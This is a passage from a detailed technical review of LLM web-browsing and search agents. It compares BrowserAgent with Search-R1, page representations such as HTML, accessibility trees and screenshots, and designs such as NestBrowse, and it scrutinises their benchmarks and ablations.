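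With GPT-4o, WebWalker answered 37.5% of questions correctly, ranging from 55.0% on the easiest single-page questions to 15.8% on the hardest two-page ones. The best commercial search system, Tongyi, scored 40.7% overall, slightly more than WebWalker, which started from the right website and followed its links. The two approaches seem to complement each other, because adding WebWalker's saved notes to a simple search pipeline improved results at every difficulty level, especially on questions that needed two pages. These results are from January 2025, and today's models would probably do much better with either method.

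WebThinker's explorer can both run new searches and follow links from the pages it finds. Its developers, Li and colleagues, describe it as clicking links and buttons, but it fetches pages with a crawler, and they list exploring graphical interfaces as future work. In April 2025 they measured the explorer's contribution by removing parts of the system:

| Version | Science questions (GPQA) | GAIA | WebWalkerQA | Humanity's Last Exam |
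|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 70.7% | 48.5% | 46.5% | 15.8% |
| Without following links | 69.7% | 42.7% | 42.6% | 15.2% |
| Without the explorer | 63.6% | 38.8% | 38.5% | 12.0% |

Following links added 5.8 points on GAIA and 3.9 on WebWalkerQA, where answers are more likely to be deep within a site. It added a point or less on the other two tests, which consist of difficult academic questions. The GAIA gain is only six of 103 questions, and Li and colleagues used WebWalkerQA data in training, which may have raised all three scores on that test. Even so, the ablation suggests that an agent can get a useful part of the benefit of browsing just by downloading one page after another.

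A program can bypass some controls in the same way because the site records their settings in the address. On the World Aquatics website, the addresses for the final and semi-finals of the women's 50-metre freestyle differ only in a short label at the end. A program can request the other page by changing the label, though it may still need a browser to display the results.

Cai and colleagues allow such shortcuts in their benchmark of 100 tasks that combine finding information with operating pages. They count an operation goal as complete if the evidence shows the required outcome, even if the agent edited an address or sent a request directly to the site. Their untrained model completed 15.8% of these goals with search tools alone and 47.8% with browser controls alone. So shortcuts replaced some of the clicking, but the model completed about three times as many goals with a browser.

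### Interacting only when the page requires it

Hu and colleagues' SodiumAgent decides page by page whether to interact. It fills in tables like the one on Italian households, cell by cell. The test set has 2,149 cells across 105 tables, derived from 48 academic papers in fields such as demographics, sport, finance and climate.

For each web page, the agent compares two versions of the text. One comes from the HTML alone, and the other from the page after a browser has rendered it. The agent classes the page as dynamic if any of these conditions holds:

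- The rendered version has relevant facts, such as dates or table rows, that are missing from the HTML version.
- The rendered version shows headings, tabs or page numbers whose contents are missing from the HTML version.
- The HTML version looks cut off, consists mostly of standard text, or is much less informative.
- The HTML version mentions controls such as dropdowns or "load more" buttons without including what they reveal.

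On a static page, the agent reads the text and links along with a screenshot. On a dynamic page, it starts with a list of common controls, can add unusual ones the list missed, and clicks to reveal more. It is instructed to open everything available before it returns an answer, passes on links to explore, or gives up. It handles PDFs and image files separately, viewing them page by page.

The agent cannot type on a page, so a search box that requires words could stop it. It can still reach some of those results by proposing new addresses based on links it has seen. If a site has a results page for 2024 and the table needs 2025, the agent can change the year in the address.

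Hu and colleagues report that 91.18% of the agent's page inspections used the interactive mode. The last page inspected was dynamic for 1,901 cells, static for 220 and an online document for 28. These figures don't show how many pages needed a click, because a page counts as dynamic if its facts appear when a browser renders it, even if nobody has to press anything afterwards. A dropdown that appears without its contents can also make a page count as dynamic, whether or not the answer depends on it. Some pages are also counted more than once, because the agent filled 1,545 cells from a page it had already used for a neighbouring cell.

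The benefit of interaction is harder to determine. The agent answered 92.43% of cells correctly when the last page was dynamic and 90.91% when it was static. The two groups contain different cells, so comparing them can't show how accurate the agent would have been if it had read the dynamic pages without clicking. Hu and colleagues tested the agent without its store of earlier pages and routes, which lowered its average accuracy per table from 91.1% to 84.4%, but they did not test it without interaction.

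The other agents tested all used GPT-5, and the best of them, AG2, averaged 46.5%. WebVoyager, which clicks through real websites, averaged only 2.9%, so being able to click was clearly not enough. Hu and colleagues think it scored low because it explored too few of the possible routes through each site.

### How often do real questions need interaction?

There is no good estimate of how much information an agent can reach only by operating the page. The closest measurement comes from Cai and colleagues, who sent an agent with browser controls to real websites and recorded facts it found, such as prices and the number of items left after filtering. A search agent then tried to recover each fact within a fixed budget. It recovered 40% and failed on 31%. The remaining 29% apparently did not pass the researchers' checks for stability and reliability.

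Cai and colleagues attribute 18 of those 31 percentage points to facts that depend on interaction and 13 to the limits of the search attempt. About a quarter of the facts that passed the checks depended on interaction. But an agent that was already operating pages chose these facts, so prices and filtered counts are probably more common among them than in people's everyday questions. The result also depends on the search tools and the budget, as the researchers acknowledge.

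The benchmarks can't fill this gap because their designers chose tasks to test particular abilities. SGR-Bench includes only questions that depend on a site's settings, and WebWalkerQA uses only pages that can be reached through links. Hu and colleagues started from real research papers but kept only those whose data were public and spread over several pages. The older finding that many web pages work without JavaScript doesn't cover the questions people bring to those pages.

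Researchers could get a better estimate by taking a random sample of user requests and trying to answer each one from downloaded HTML, from pages rendered in a browser, and from pages that an agent operates. For factual questions, the share that requires an agent to operate the page is probably below Cai and colleagues' figure of a quarter, since search engines can often find the same fact on another site. Text from another site can't satisfy requests like Leo's reward chart, where the user wants something done on the page.

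## Does an agent trained to browse answer better than one trained to search?

An agent with a browser might answer better even when the answer is static text, if clicking and scrolling helped the model understand what it finds. Yu and colleagues tested this in October 2025 with BrowserAgent, a small model that they trained to work through a browser. It scored higher than Search-R1, a model of the same size trained to query a search engine. But the two agents also differed in their copies of Wikipedia, their search engines, the limits on their work and their training, so the browser may not explain the higher score.

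Yu and colleagues argue that pipelines limit how deeply an agent can explore, because parsers and summarisers turn a changeable page into a short fixed text, and that calling these extra tools is expensive. They also argue that an agent that scrolls through pages itself has to learn to find and combine information instead of leaving that to a larger model. Their experiment tests only answer quality. They report how fast their browsers ran during training, but not what either design costs per question.

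### How the agent learned to browse

The starting point was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters. With a browser and no further training, it answered 12.4% of questions correctly by exact match, averaged over six question sets. The same model scored 14.3% from memory alone and 25.7% when given three retrieved passages with each question, according to figures in *Search-R1*. Without further training, a model of this size apparently can't make good use of a browser.

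Yu and colleagues first had GPT-4.1 operate the browser and recorded each page, thought and action. They collected 5,300 runs on questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions (NQ), a set of basic factual questions. About 4,000 runs were limited to six steps, and the other 1,300, on harder HotpotQA questions, were limited to 30. They then trained the small model to produce what GPT-4.1 had written at each step, a method called *supervised fine-tuning*. This raised its average score from 12.4% to 39.4%.

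The second stage, *rejection fine-tuning*, trained the model on its own correct attempts. The model tried each training question four times, and the researchers kept the questions it got right at least once and wrong at least once. For each of these, they chose the correct attempt with the most reasoning steps, on the theory that more steps mean deeper thinking. They then trained the model again on 1,073 of these attempts, mixed with 80% of the GPT-4.1 runs to preserve its answer formatting. The average rose by another 1.3 points, to 40.7%, so nearly all of the agent's skill with a browser came from imitating GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

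BrowserAgent also handles old pages unusually. Many agents keep everything they have read in the context, but BrowserAgent sees only the current page. While reasoning, the model can write down a conclusion, which its instructions say must be directly usable to answer the user's question. The software saves these notes and discards the page when the agent moves on. If $q$ is the question and $m_i$ is any note written at step $i$, the context at step $t$ is

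$$c_t = (q,\; o_t,\; a_1, \dots, a_{t-1},\; m_1, \dots, m_{t-1}).$$

The context no longer contains the earlier observations, $o_1$ to $o_{t-1}$. A note takes a sentence or two, while a page can take thousands of tokens, so the context grows slowly and the agent can work for 30 steps without filling it.

In one published run, an agent was asked whether the bands Skin Yard and Ostava were both from the United States. It searched for Skin Yard, noted that the band came from Seattle, and searched for Ostava. By then the first page of results had left the context, but the note was still there. The second search showed that Ostava came from Bulgaria, and the agent answered.

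### The scores against Search-R1

Questions in NQ and PopQA mostly need one lookup. HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle are multi-hop sets, whose questions require combining several facts. Both agents trained on questions from NQ and HotpotQA, and the other four sets were new to them.

Search-R1 has two main versions at this size. One started from the instruct model that BrowserAgent also used, and the other from Qwen's base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Yu and colleagues compared BrowserAgent only with the instruct version, so the table adds the base version's scores from the *Search-R1* paper. All scores are exact match, in per cent.

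| Question set | BrowserAgent | Search-R1 (instruct) | Search-R1 (base) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 38.8 | 39.3 | 48.0 |
| PopQA | 43.1 | 39.7 | 45.7 |
| HotpotQA | 45.8 | 37.0 | 43.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 49.8 | 41.4 | 38.2 |
| MuSiQue | 16.4 | 14.6 | 19.6 |
| Bamboogle | 50.4 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| Average of all six | 40.7 | 34.8 | 39.7 |
| Average of the four multi-hop sets | 40.6 | 32.5 | 36.1 |

The abstract describes the gain as "around 20%" on multi-hop sets such as HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle. This is a relative figure. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, for example, it is

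$$\frac{49.8 - 41.4}{41.4} \approx 20\%,$$

or 8.4 more correct answers per hundred questions. The same calculation gives 24% for HotpotQA and 37% for Bamboogle, so "around 20%" is on the modest side for the three sets it names. MuSiQue, which the abstract leaves out, improved by 12%, or 1.8 points. Across the four multi-hop sets, the gain is about 8 points, or 25%. Across all six sets, it is about 6 points, or 17%, and on NQ the agent trained to search did slightly better.

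The choice of baseline matters more than whether the gain is reported in points or percentages. Comparing agents that started from the same model is sensible, but the base version of Search-R1 was the stronger one, and BrowserAgent beat it by only one point on average. That lead depends on Bamboogle, which has 125 questions but counts as much in the average as sets with thousands. Without Bamboogle, the base version leads by 39.0% to 38.8%. The base version also did better on both single-lookup sets and on MuSiQue, while BrowserAgent's clearest win over it was on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

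Yu and colleagues reported results for a seventh set, TriviaQA, in an appendix. BrowserAgent scored 20.6%, while the instruct version of Search-R1 had scored 61.0%. Including this set in the average would put Search-R1 ahead, 38.5% to 37.8%.

But that drop is mostly due to formatting, because BrowserAgent often answers in a form that exact match rejects. On the question about the two bands, the reference answer was "no", and the agent gave two correct sentences saying where each band was from. Three other language models, judging the TriviaQA answers by majority vote, accepted 60.0%. Search-R1 was less likely to lose points this way because exact match was its reward throughout training. BrowserAgent's training used exact match only to select the thousand or so examples for the second stage.

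Exact match is therefore probably unfair to BrowserAgent. The three judges gave it an average of 48.4% on the original six sets, but they did not judge Search-R1's answers. The nearest substitute is *SearchGym* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), which used a different model to judge several search agents. On the same six sets, the base version of Search-R1 averaged 50.8%, slightly above BrowserAgent, and the instruct versions averaged about 38% and 40%. These scores are only a rough guide, because *SearchGym* sampled up to 1,000 questions per set, returned five documents per search and allowed up to 64 turns. Some rows of its table also match exact-match scores published earlier, so the table may mix judged and exact-match scores.

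### What the notes and the step limit contributed

Yu and colleagues varied the notes, the old pages and the step limit, using up to 1,000 questions from each set. They ran most of these tests on the agent after its first stage of training.

| Training | Old pages in context | Notes | Step limit | Average exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | Yes | Yes | 6 | 33.4% |
| First stage | No | Yes | 6 | 34.2% |
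| First stage | No | No | 30 | 34.8% |
| First stage | No | Yes | 30 | 39.2% |
| Both stages | No | Yes | 6 | 34.3% |
| Both stages | No | Yes | 15 | 38.0% |
| Both stages | No | Yes | 30 | 40.7% |

With a limit of six steps, the fully trained agent scored 34.3%, just below the 34.8% of the Search-R1 version it was meant to beat. It outperformed that version only when allowed more steps. Raising the limit from six to 30 increased the average number of steps taken only from 3.6 to 4.3. Presumably a minority of hard questions needed more than six steps, and the lower limit stopped the agent before it could finish them.

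Search-R1 could take at most four actions, each a search or an answer. One search returns three passages, while a browsing agent may need one step to search, another to open an article and more to scroll through it. A six-step limit for the browsing agent may therefore be a closer match to Search-R1's limit than a 30-step one. A higher limit might have helped Search-R1 too, but its developers trained it with a limit of four, so it might not have learned to use more.

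Removing the notes at 30 steps lowered the average from 39.2% to 34.8%, the same as Search-R1. Yu and colleagues explain the benefit of notes with a two-part question, "Who is the father of the greatest basketball player of all time?" An agent that settles on Michael Jordan and then forgets why it was looking him up may search in circles. If this were the main reason, notes should help most on multi-hop questions, but the gain there was slightly smaller, averaging 4.2 points compared with 4.6 on NQ and 4.9 on PopQA. Perhaps notes also help the agent keep track of what it has already tried, or lead it to state the answer before moving on.

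The agent without notes had also lost its old pages, so it could see only the current page and a list of its past actions. The result shows that an agent needs some record of what it has read, but not that notes are better than keeping the pages, because no version kept the pages without notes. The closest test kept the notes and added or removed the old pages, with a limit of six steps. Removing the pages raised the average by 0.8 points, mostly because of gains of 3.8 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 1.6 on NQ.

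The sampling makes small differences like this hard to interpret. For example, the fully trained agent scored 49.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA in the main results but 45.7% in the step-limit test, although both allowed 30 steps. Model size made a clearer difference. With notes and six steps, the three-billion-parameter version averaged 28.4%, almost six points below the seven-billion-parameter version.

These tests weaken the argument against summarisers. When BrowserAgent takes notes on a page, it keeps the parts that seem relevant to the user's question and loses the rest, much as a summariser does in a pipeline. The main model does this summarising itself, and without it BrowserAgent loses its lead over Search-R1.

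Having the agent do its own summarising may have advantages. A summariser like WebDancer's works from a short goal written before anyone has read the page, while BrowserAgent writes its notes with the whole question and its earlier findings in view. It can also scroll further before deciding what to keep. But if it discards a table row that turns out to matter later, it has to go back to the page, as a pipeline would. The experiment doesn't show whether its notes are better than a separate summariser's, since no version used one.

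### Two different Wikipedias

In the BrowserAgent experiment, a real browser displayed an offline copy of Wikipedia from 2022, although Yu and colleagues describe the agent as learning from real-time interaction with live, dynamic web pages. The agent could type in a search box and follow links, but it encountered no live prices or shop filters. Researchers had written the questions for encyclopedia text. The experiment therefore barely tested the strongest reason to use a browser, which is to reach content that appears only after someone operates a page.

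The agent read an accessibility tree simplified by fixed rules, rather than raw pages. These rules do part of what a parser does, but they keep links and buttons that a parser would usually remove.

The complaint about parsers and summarisers doesn't fit Search-R1, which has neither. WebDancer, which the abstract criticises by name, does use a summariser but is missing from the comparison. Among the baselines, Search-o1 is closest to the criticised design, and it averaged 16.7%. That score comes from the *Search-R1* paper, which tested Search-o1's method using an untrained seven-billion-parameter model and stored passages. It is therefore weak evidence of how well a trained agent with a capable summariser would do when reading web pages.

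Yu and colleagues appear to have taken all their baseline scores from that paper rather than running the systems again, since all 42 match to the third decimal place. Their agent and Search-R1 therefore worked under different conditions:

| | BrowserAgent | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia copy | 2022, whole articles | 2018, short passages |
| Search results | A page of up to 25 results with extracts | Three passages, up to 500 tokens in total |
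| Limit | 30 browser steps | Four searches or answers |
| Earlier material | Notes and past actions | Everything retrieved so far |
| Main source of training | 5,300 runs by GPT-4.1 | Trial and error, rewarded for exact matches |

The Wikipedia copies differed in content as well as age. The standard 2018 passage collection, which Search-R1 used, has no tables, infoboxes or lists, and divides articles into 100-word passages (Xiong and Zhang, 2026, *SimpleWikiSearch*). Infoboxes often contain the facts that multi-hop questions ask for, such as a birthplace or a director. BrowserAgent could read this material. In the run about the two bands, the search results included infobox text giving each band's place of origin.

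But the missing infoboxes can't explain everything. With a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, the search agent trained by Zhang and colleagues scored 74.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA according to their judge, while BrowserAgent scored 60.1% according to its own judges. A newer copy can also lower a score, because the reference answers stay the same while the articles change.

The search engine could also account for much of the gap. Search-R1's developers trained versions of the base model that received one, three or five passages per search. These averaged 37.5%, 43.1% and 40.0% over seven question sets. Going from one passage to three added 5.6 points, nearly as much as BrowserAgent's whole lead over the instruct version. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) likewise found that the choice of search engine affects how such agents train and how robust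 they are afterwards.

BrowserAgent sometimes behaved like a search agent. In the run about the two bands, it typed two queries, read the extracts in the results and answered without opening an article. Search-R1 could have done the same with those queries. Yu and colleagues don't report how often BrowserAgent clicked or scrolled, but it averaged 4.3 steps per question, including the answer, so it can't usually have explored many pages in depth.

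The effect of the training is just as hard to separate from the effect of the browser. Yu and colleagues stress that their agent needed much less data than Search-R1, which went through 500 rounds of training with 512 attempts in each. But BrowserAgent learned from 5,300 demonstrations by GPT-4.1, which contain a good deal of skill that Search-R1 had to discover by trial and error. No baseline learned to use a search engine from GPT-4.1's demonstrations, so we can't tell from the study whether such an agent would have matched BrowserAgent.

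### A fairer comparison

To isolate the effect of the browser, researchers would start two agents from the same model and give both the same copy of Wikipedia and the same search engine. GPT-4.1 would answer the same training questions twice, once with search-and-fetch tools and once by operating pages, and each agent would learn from the matching demonstrations. Both would then go through the same second stage of training. The researchers would run each agent with and without notes and have the same judges grade all the answers. They would use a third agent, with a separate summariser, to test the original complaint.

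The budget is the hardest thing to equalise. *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026), which compares three ways for an agent to control its searches, holds the models, questions and search components fixed and allows each agent 50 decisions. But one of its agents can write code that combines several dependent searches in a single decision, so equal numbers of decisions don't mean equal amounts of work. A comparison of a browser and a search tool would be better if it plotted accuracy against total tokens read and also reported the number of steps.

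Researchers already run tests this controlled on parts of the problem. Selvam and Ghosh compared search services while keeping the agent, its instructions and its page fetcher the same. Because papers on search agents often leave out details of their setup, Xiong and Zhang published an offline Wikipedia environment that specifies everything from the copy of the encyclopedia to the rule for submitting an answer. A browser could display the same articles and use the same search index.

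Even a perfectly matched test on Wikipedia would measure only how well the agents find and read static text. To measure the value of operating pages, a test would also need questions whose answers can be reached only by using filters or forms.

### Since the study

Yu and colleagues published the BrowserAgent paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, and they still give the gain as "around 20%" in the abstract. They have also released the trained model and training data, so others could repeat the experiment, but no independent replication seems to have appeared. NestBrowse, which Li and colleagues trained to browse two months later, doesn't settle the question either, because their results table compares systems built on different models.

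Some developers of browsing agents now use a search tool for research questions. Qwen-UI-Agent completes 73.6% of WebArena's tasks by operating web pages, but for questions that need long searches, its developers replace many of the repetitive browser actions with calls to a search service. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes this as more efficient.

Newer models have also outscored BrowserAgent without using a browser. Xiong and Zhang gave Qwen3.5-4B, a model slightly more than half BrowserAgent's size, simple tools for searching Wikipedia and opening articles, with no extra training. On the five question sets that the two studies share, a judge model accepted an average of 66.3% of its answers, while BrowserAgent's judges had accepted 48.2%. We can't attribute the whole 18-point gap to the model, because the newer agent had a 2026 copy of Wikipedia with its tables intact and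 the judges differed. Still, the gap is about three times BrowserAgent's lead over the instruct version of Search-R1.

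## Should the whole page go into the model's context?

Software turns a page into text or an image before any agent receives it, even if the agent works through a real browser, as BrowserAgent does. Every version omits part of the page. Fuller versions help strong models operate a single complicated page. In research across dozens of pages, full copies soon fill the context window, so most agents select what to keep.

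### One fragment in five forms

Suppose a shop's page shows a kettle on sale, and a cookie notice covers the button for buying it. The HTML might look like this:

```html
<div class="card" style="z-index:1">
  <img src="arden.jpg">
  <h3>Arden kettle</h3>
  <s>£40</s> <b>£28</b>
  <button id="12">Add to basket</button>
  <a id="13" href="/arden/reviews">212 reviews</a>
</div>
<div class="notice" style="z-index:9">
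  <button id="14">Accept cookies</button>
</div>
```

This version keeps the structure, the link's address and a number for each control. The "s" tag crosses out the old price, and the higher z-index puts the notice on top of the card. Agent software normally generates this text from the current DOM and adds the numbers itself. The photograph appears only as a file name, and any styling stored in a separate file is missing unless the software copies it in.

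A *pruned DOM* omits elements that a program or a model considers irrelevant. If the goal is to buy the kettle, it might contain only this:

```html
<h3>Arden kettle</h3>
<b>£28</b>
<button id="12">Add to basket</button>
```

The model gets the right price and the right button. It doesn't know about the notice, so its click fails for no visible reason.

A simplified accessibility tree keeps all three controls:

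```
heading "Arden kettle"
text "£40 £28"
[12] button "Add to basket"
[13] link "212 reviews"
[14] button "Accept cookies"
```

The model can now dismiss the notice, but its input doesn't show that the notice covers the button or that the shop has crossed out £40.

A screenshot with marked elements shows both. The software draws the numbers 12, 13 and 14 on the image, and the model clicks by number, as the agent in *Probe to Act* (2026) does. The image leaves out the link's address and everything below the edge of the screen.

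Finally, a parser might extract this text:

```
### Arden kettle
£40 £28
[212 reviews](/arden/reviews)
```

Both buttons are gone. A summariser could shorten the rest to "The Arden kettle costs £28", which answers a question about the price but doesn't help an agent buy the kettle.

### Stronger models gain from fuller pages

*Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) compared some of these forms on WorkArena, a set of 330 office tasks, such as filtering lists and ordering equipment, in the business software ServiceNow. Each model worked from the accessibility tree, from HTML with layout information, or from the tree plus a screenshot. The table lists some of the models and the percentage of tasks each completed.

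| Model | Tree | HTML | Tree and screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 55.8 | 73.3 | 59.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4 | 67.0 | 53.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, large thinking budget | 45.5 | 56.7 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, small thinking budget | 28.5 | 34.5 | 32.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 46.7 | 38.8 | No image input |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning effort | 46.4 | 27.6 | No image input |
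| Average input per step, in tokens | 6,720 | 56,653 | 7,446 |

HTML took more than eight times as many tokens as the tree. HTML helped the stronger models, especially when they could reason for longer, and hurt most of the weaker ones. Nearly all the gains came from filtering lists, sorting them and reading dashboards. Most models did worse with HTML when filling in forms.

The failed actions suggest why. With HTML, the models made fewer clicks that were blocked by an overlapping element, such as the cookie notice over the kettle's button. Enomoto and colleagues think the stronger models worked out the overlap from the z-index, but they didn't test this by removing the z-index. GPT-OSS-20B, however, more often tried to use elements that did not exist.

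Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*, looked for the parts of a page that an agent can't do without. They took steps from successful runs, deleted the elements that the agent had called relevant, and checked whether the agent failed. If it did, they narrowed the deletion to the smallest set of elements that still caused failure. These sets averaged fewer than two elements, on pages of tens of thousands of tokens.

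In principle, then, nearly all of a page can be left out, but the essential parts differ between sites. Deleting all text would have removed something essential in 59.5% of the 42 cases from WebLinx, a collection of recorded browsing sessions, and in 30.5% of the 59 cases from WorkArena. The current value of a field was essential in 22.0% of the WorkArena cases, and a parser that extracts only the text of an article would probably drop it. These percentages are rough because the samples are small.

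### How NestBrowse reads a page

These tests involved at most 15 steps, mostly on a few screens. A research agent may open dozens of unrelated pages. Li and colleagues, who released NestBrowse in December 2025, note that a single page can easily exceed 64,000 tokens and may exceed a million. Their agent's context window holds 128,000. Cutting off long pages would make them fit but lose everything after the cut.

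NestBrowse reads each page outside the main context and brings back an extract. Its *outer loop* is the usual cycle of reasoning and acting, with four tools:

| Tool | What the model supplies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Search | One or more queries | Google returns ten results for each |
| Visit | An address and a goal | The browser opens the page, and the model receives an extract |
| Click | An element and a goal | The browser clicks the element, and the model receives an extract of any new page |
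| Fill | An element and some text | The browser types the text into a field |

Whenever a visit or a click opens a new page, an *inner loop* reads it:

1. The software converts the page into structured text, with an identifier for each control, and divides it into segments $P_1, \dots, P_N$.
2. The model reads the first segment together with the goal $g_t$ that the outer loop supplied at step $t$. It copies anything relevant into a temporary workspace $W$, which starts empty.
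3. It does the same for every other segment, updating the workspace each time:

$$W \leftarrow W \cup f(P_i, g_t).$$

4. After the last segment, the outer loop receives the finished workspace and never sees the rest of the page.

Here $f(P_i, g_t)$ is whatever the model extracts from segment $P_i$ for the goal $g_t$. If the goal is to find the kettle's price, the segment containing "£28" adds a line to the workspace, while the menus and the footer add nothing.

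The prompts in the paper's appendix differ from the formula. For each segment, the model notes where the relevant material is, quotes the evidence as fully as it can, and adds a summary. From the second segment on, it also receives the evidence and summary so far and must merge everything into a new version. The model can shorten or change earlier evidence as it rewrites, whereas a set union would keep that evidence intact.

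The inner loop is therefore a goal-conditioned summariser, like the one in WebDancer, but it works on a page rendered by a browser. It also has to keep button identifiers in its extract, because the outer loop can't click a button whose identifier is missing.

NestBrowse has no scrolling or in-page search. Li and colleagues argue that these actions limit how much of a page the agent reads at once but don't help it find what it needs. An agent that scrolled through a page in ten parts would take ten steps of the outer loop and put all ten parts in its context. The inner loop reads the same parts without taking ten outer-loop steps or adding all the text to that context.

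That argument holds only if the goal is right and the extraction is good. It also doesn't account for pages that load more entries as the user scrolls down, where scrolling is a way of operating the page. Reading every segment is wasteful if the answer is in the first one. The browsing tool in *DeepPlanner* (2025) also reads a page in segments and takes notes, but it decides after each segment whether to continue.

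### What the ablation measured

Li and colleagues tested the design by adding its two main parts, the smaller set of tools and the extraction, separately and together. In every test they ran GPT-OSS-120B, without further training, on 103 GAIA questions and on XBench-DeepSearch, a set of Chinese research questions.

| Version | Only four tools | Extraction | GAIA | XBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary browser use | No | No | 46.6% | 40.0% |
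| Simplified | Yes | No | 55.3% | 40.0% |
| Compressed | No | Yes | 60.2% | 61.0% |
| NestBrowse | Yes | Yes | 73.8% | 71.0% |

On GAIA, using fewer tools added nine correct answers, extraction added 14, and both together added 28. Li and colleagues call the effect additive, but the combined gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains, which is 23. On XBench, using fewer tools added ten points with extraction but made no difference without it. Perhaps simplifying the choice of actions helps little while full pages fill the context.

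Some of the gain from extraction may come from the agent filling its context window less often. When Li and colleagues tracked their trained 30-billion-parameter agent on hard questions, the pages it had read passed 128,000 tokens in total after about 20 tool calls. About 85% of the tasks were still unfinished then, so an agent that kept every page in full would have had to stop before completing them.

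The model probably matters too. GPT-OSS-120B is one of the models that did worse with full HTML on WorkArena. A model that handles long pages well might gain less from extraction, though its context window would still fill up eventually.

The experiment doesn't measure the value of operating pages. All four versions used a browser, and the paper reports no test that removed click and fill while keeping the extraction. Such a test would need a fifth version with search, visit and the same inner loop. If that version also scored about 74% on GAIA, the gains would come from better reading, with little contribution from clicking.

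Li and colleagues did test the reading separately, on 100 questions from BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of questions with answers that are hard to find. They kept their trained 30-billion-parameter model in the outer loop and changed the model in the inner one:

| Model reading the pages | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| NestBrowse-4B | 24 |
| NestBrowse-30B | 35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 36 |

The agent answered 11 fewer questions correctly with a weak reader, NestBrowse-4B. That model scored 22.4% on the full BrowseComp when it did both the reading and the reasoning, so giving it a much stronger partner for the reasoning seems to have helped very little. Above a certain level, though, a better reader may not matter much, since the agent answered only one more question correctly with GPT-OSS-120B as the reader than with NestBrowse-30B.

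Training a model to summarise can also help. *ReSum* (2025) condenses an agent's growing history instead of each page, and a 30-billion-parameter summariser, trained for this task, consistently did better than the model it was trained from.

### NestBrowse against WebSailor-V2

The closest substitute for the missing test is a comparison between NestBrowse and *WebSailor-V2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a search-and-visit agent of the same size. The same Alibaba laboratory produced both, WebSailor-V2 first. Both agents started from the same Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, learned from questions in the same collection, and had a context window of 128,000 tokens.

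WebSailor-V2 first learned by imitating successful runs, as NestBrowse did, and then went through reinforcement learning. NestBrowse's results table includes only the version of WebSailor-V2 from before reinforcement learning, although the scores of the later version had been public since September 2025.

| Question set | NestBrowse-30B | WebSailor-V2, imitation only | WebSailor-V2, with reinforcement learning |
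|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 31.6% | 24.4% | 35.3% |
| BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | 42.6% | 28.3% | 44.1% |
| GAIA | 75.7% | 66.0% | 74.1% |
| XBench | 75.0% | 61.7% | 73.7% |

The two imitation-trained agents are reasonable to compare, and NestBrowse leads WebSailor-V2 by 7 to 14 points. But reinforcement learning raised WebSailor-V2's scores by about as much, without any browser actions. The version of WebSailor-V2 trained with reinforcement learning scores higher than NestBrowse on both versions of BrowseComp and trails it on GAIA by fewer than two questions.

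Even the 7-to-14-point lead can't be attributed to clicking, because the two systems differ in other ways. Both summarise pages according to a goal, but WebSailor-V2 uses a separate Qwen3 model for this, while NestBrowse trained one model to both reason and extract. NestBrowse loads pages in a browser, while WebSailor-V2 gets their text from Jina. WebSailor-V2 also has two tools that NestBrowse lacks, Google Scholar and a Python interpreter.

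WebSailor-V2 also shows that an agent needs a long context even when it receives only summaries. With its context limited to 32,000 tokens, the agent scored around 16% on BrowseComp, less than half its score at 128,000.

All these BrowseComp scores are now old. In July 2026, *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* reported a score of 64.1% for a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen-UI-Agent, which is slightly smaller than NestBrowse's model but scored about twice as high.

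### The case for letting the model read for itself

If the agent later needs a fact that its original goal didn't cover, NestBrowse has to open the page again and reread every segment. An agent that can scroll or search within the text can look for whatever it now needs.

OpenResearcher's search, open and find tools imitate how people do research. People open a promising document, skim it, scroll, look for particular passages and then improve their search. In the OpenResearcher paper, Li and colleagues argue that an agent that can only search has to rely on incomplete snippets, and that one that can also open pages still has to scan long documents in its context. A find tool takes the agent straight to a name or a date.

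*RIVO* (2026) describes similar tools for a small research agent, LiteResearcher-4B. When the agent opens a page, it can choose a starting position and the number of lines to display. This works like scrolling and lets the agent read a long page in parts without a summariser.

OpenResearcher's trained model has about as many parameters as NestBrowse-30B. It scored 26.3% on BrowseComp, 64.1% on GAIA and 65.0% on XBench, below NestBrowse on all three. However, it started from a different base model and learned from stored documents, so the gap is weak evidence about how the two ways of reading compare.

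Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch-then-Explore*, ran a much better controlled test. They gave the same agent the same search engine and changed only how it could read pages:

- It could not open pages and had only the search snippets.
- A visit tool returned the part of the page most relevant to a goal.
- A visit tool returned a summary written by a separate model.
- An open tool displayed part of a page, and a find tool searched the page that was open.
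- A fetch tool saved the full text of each page to a file, which the agent could search or read later.

The last method, the researchers' own, keeps the full text of each page available without filling the context window. Fetching a page saves it to a file and adds only a short record to the context, with the file's name and length. The agent can then search all its saved pages at once, see up to 20 matches with a few lines around each, and read up to 200 lines at a time from any file.

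This method had the highest accuracy on BrowseComp with all three models tested. On WideSearch, where agents fill in tables from many pages, it generally matched or beat the other methods. Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to the agent returning to pages it had left, which it did far more often than with the other tools. They used 200 of the 1,266 BrowseComp questions, so a small lead could be due to chance.

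Their result is evidence against relying on a single summary made when the page arrives, but not evidence for putting whole pages in the context, since the winning method kept them out. NestBrowse's approach remains partly untested, because no version used a reader trained together with the agent. The saved files are also plain text, so the agent couldn't click anything in them.

### Selecting parts of a page

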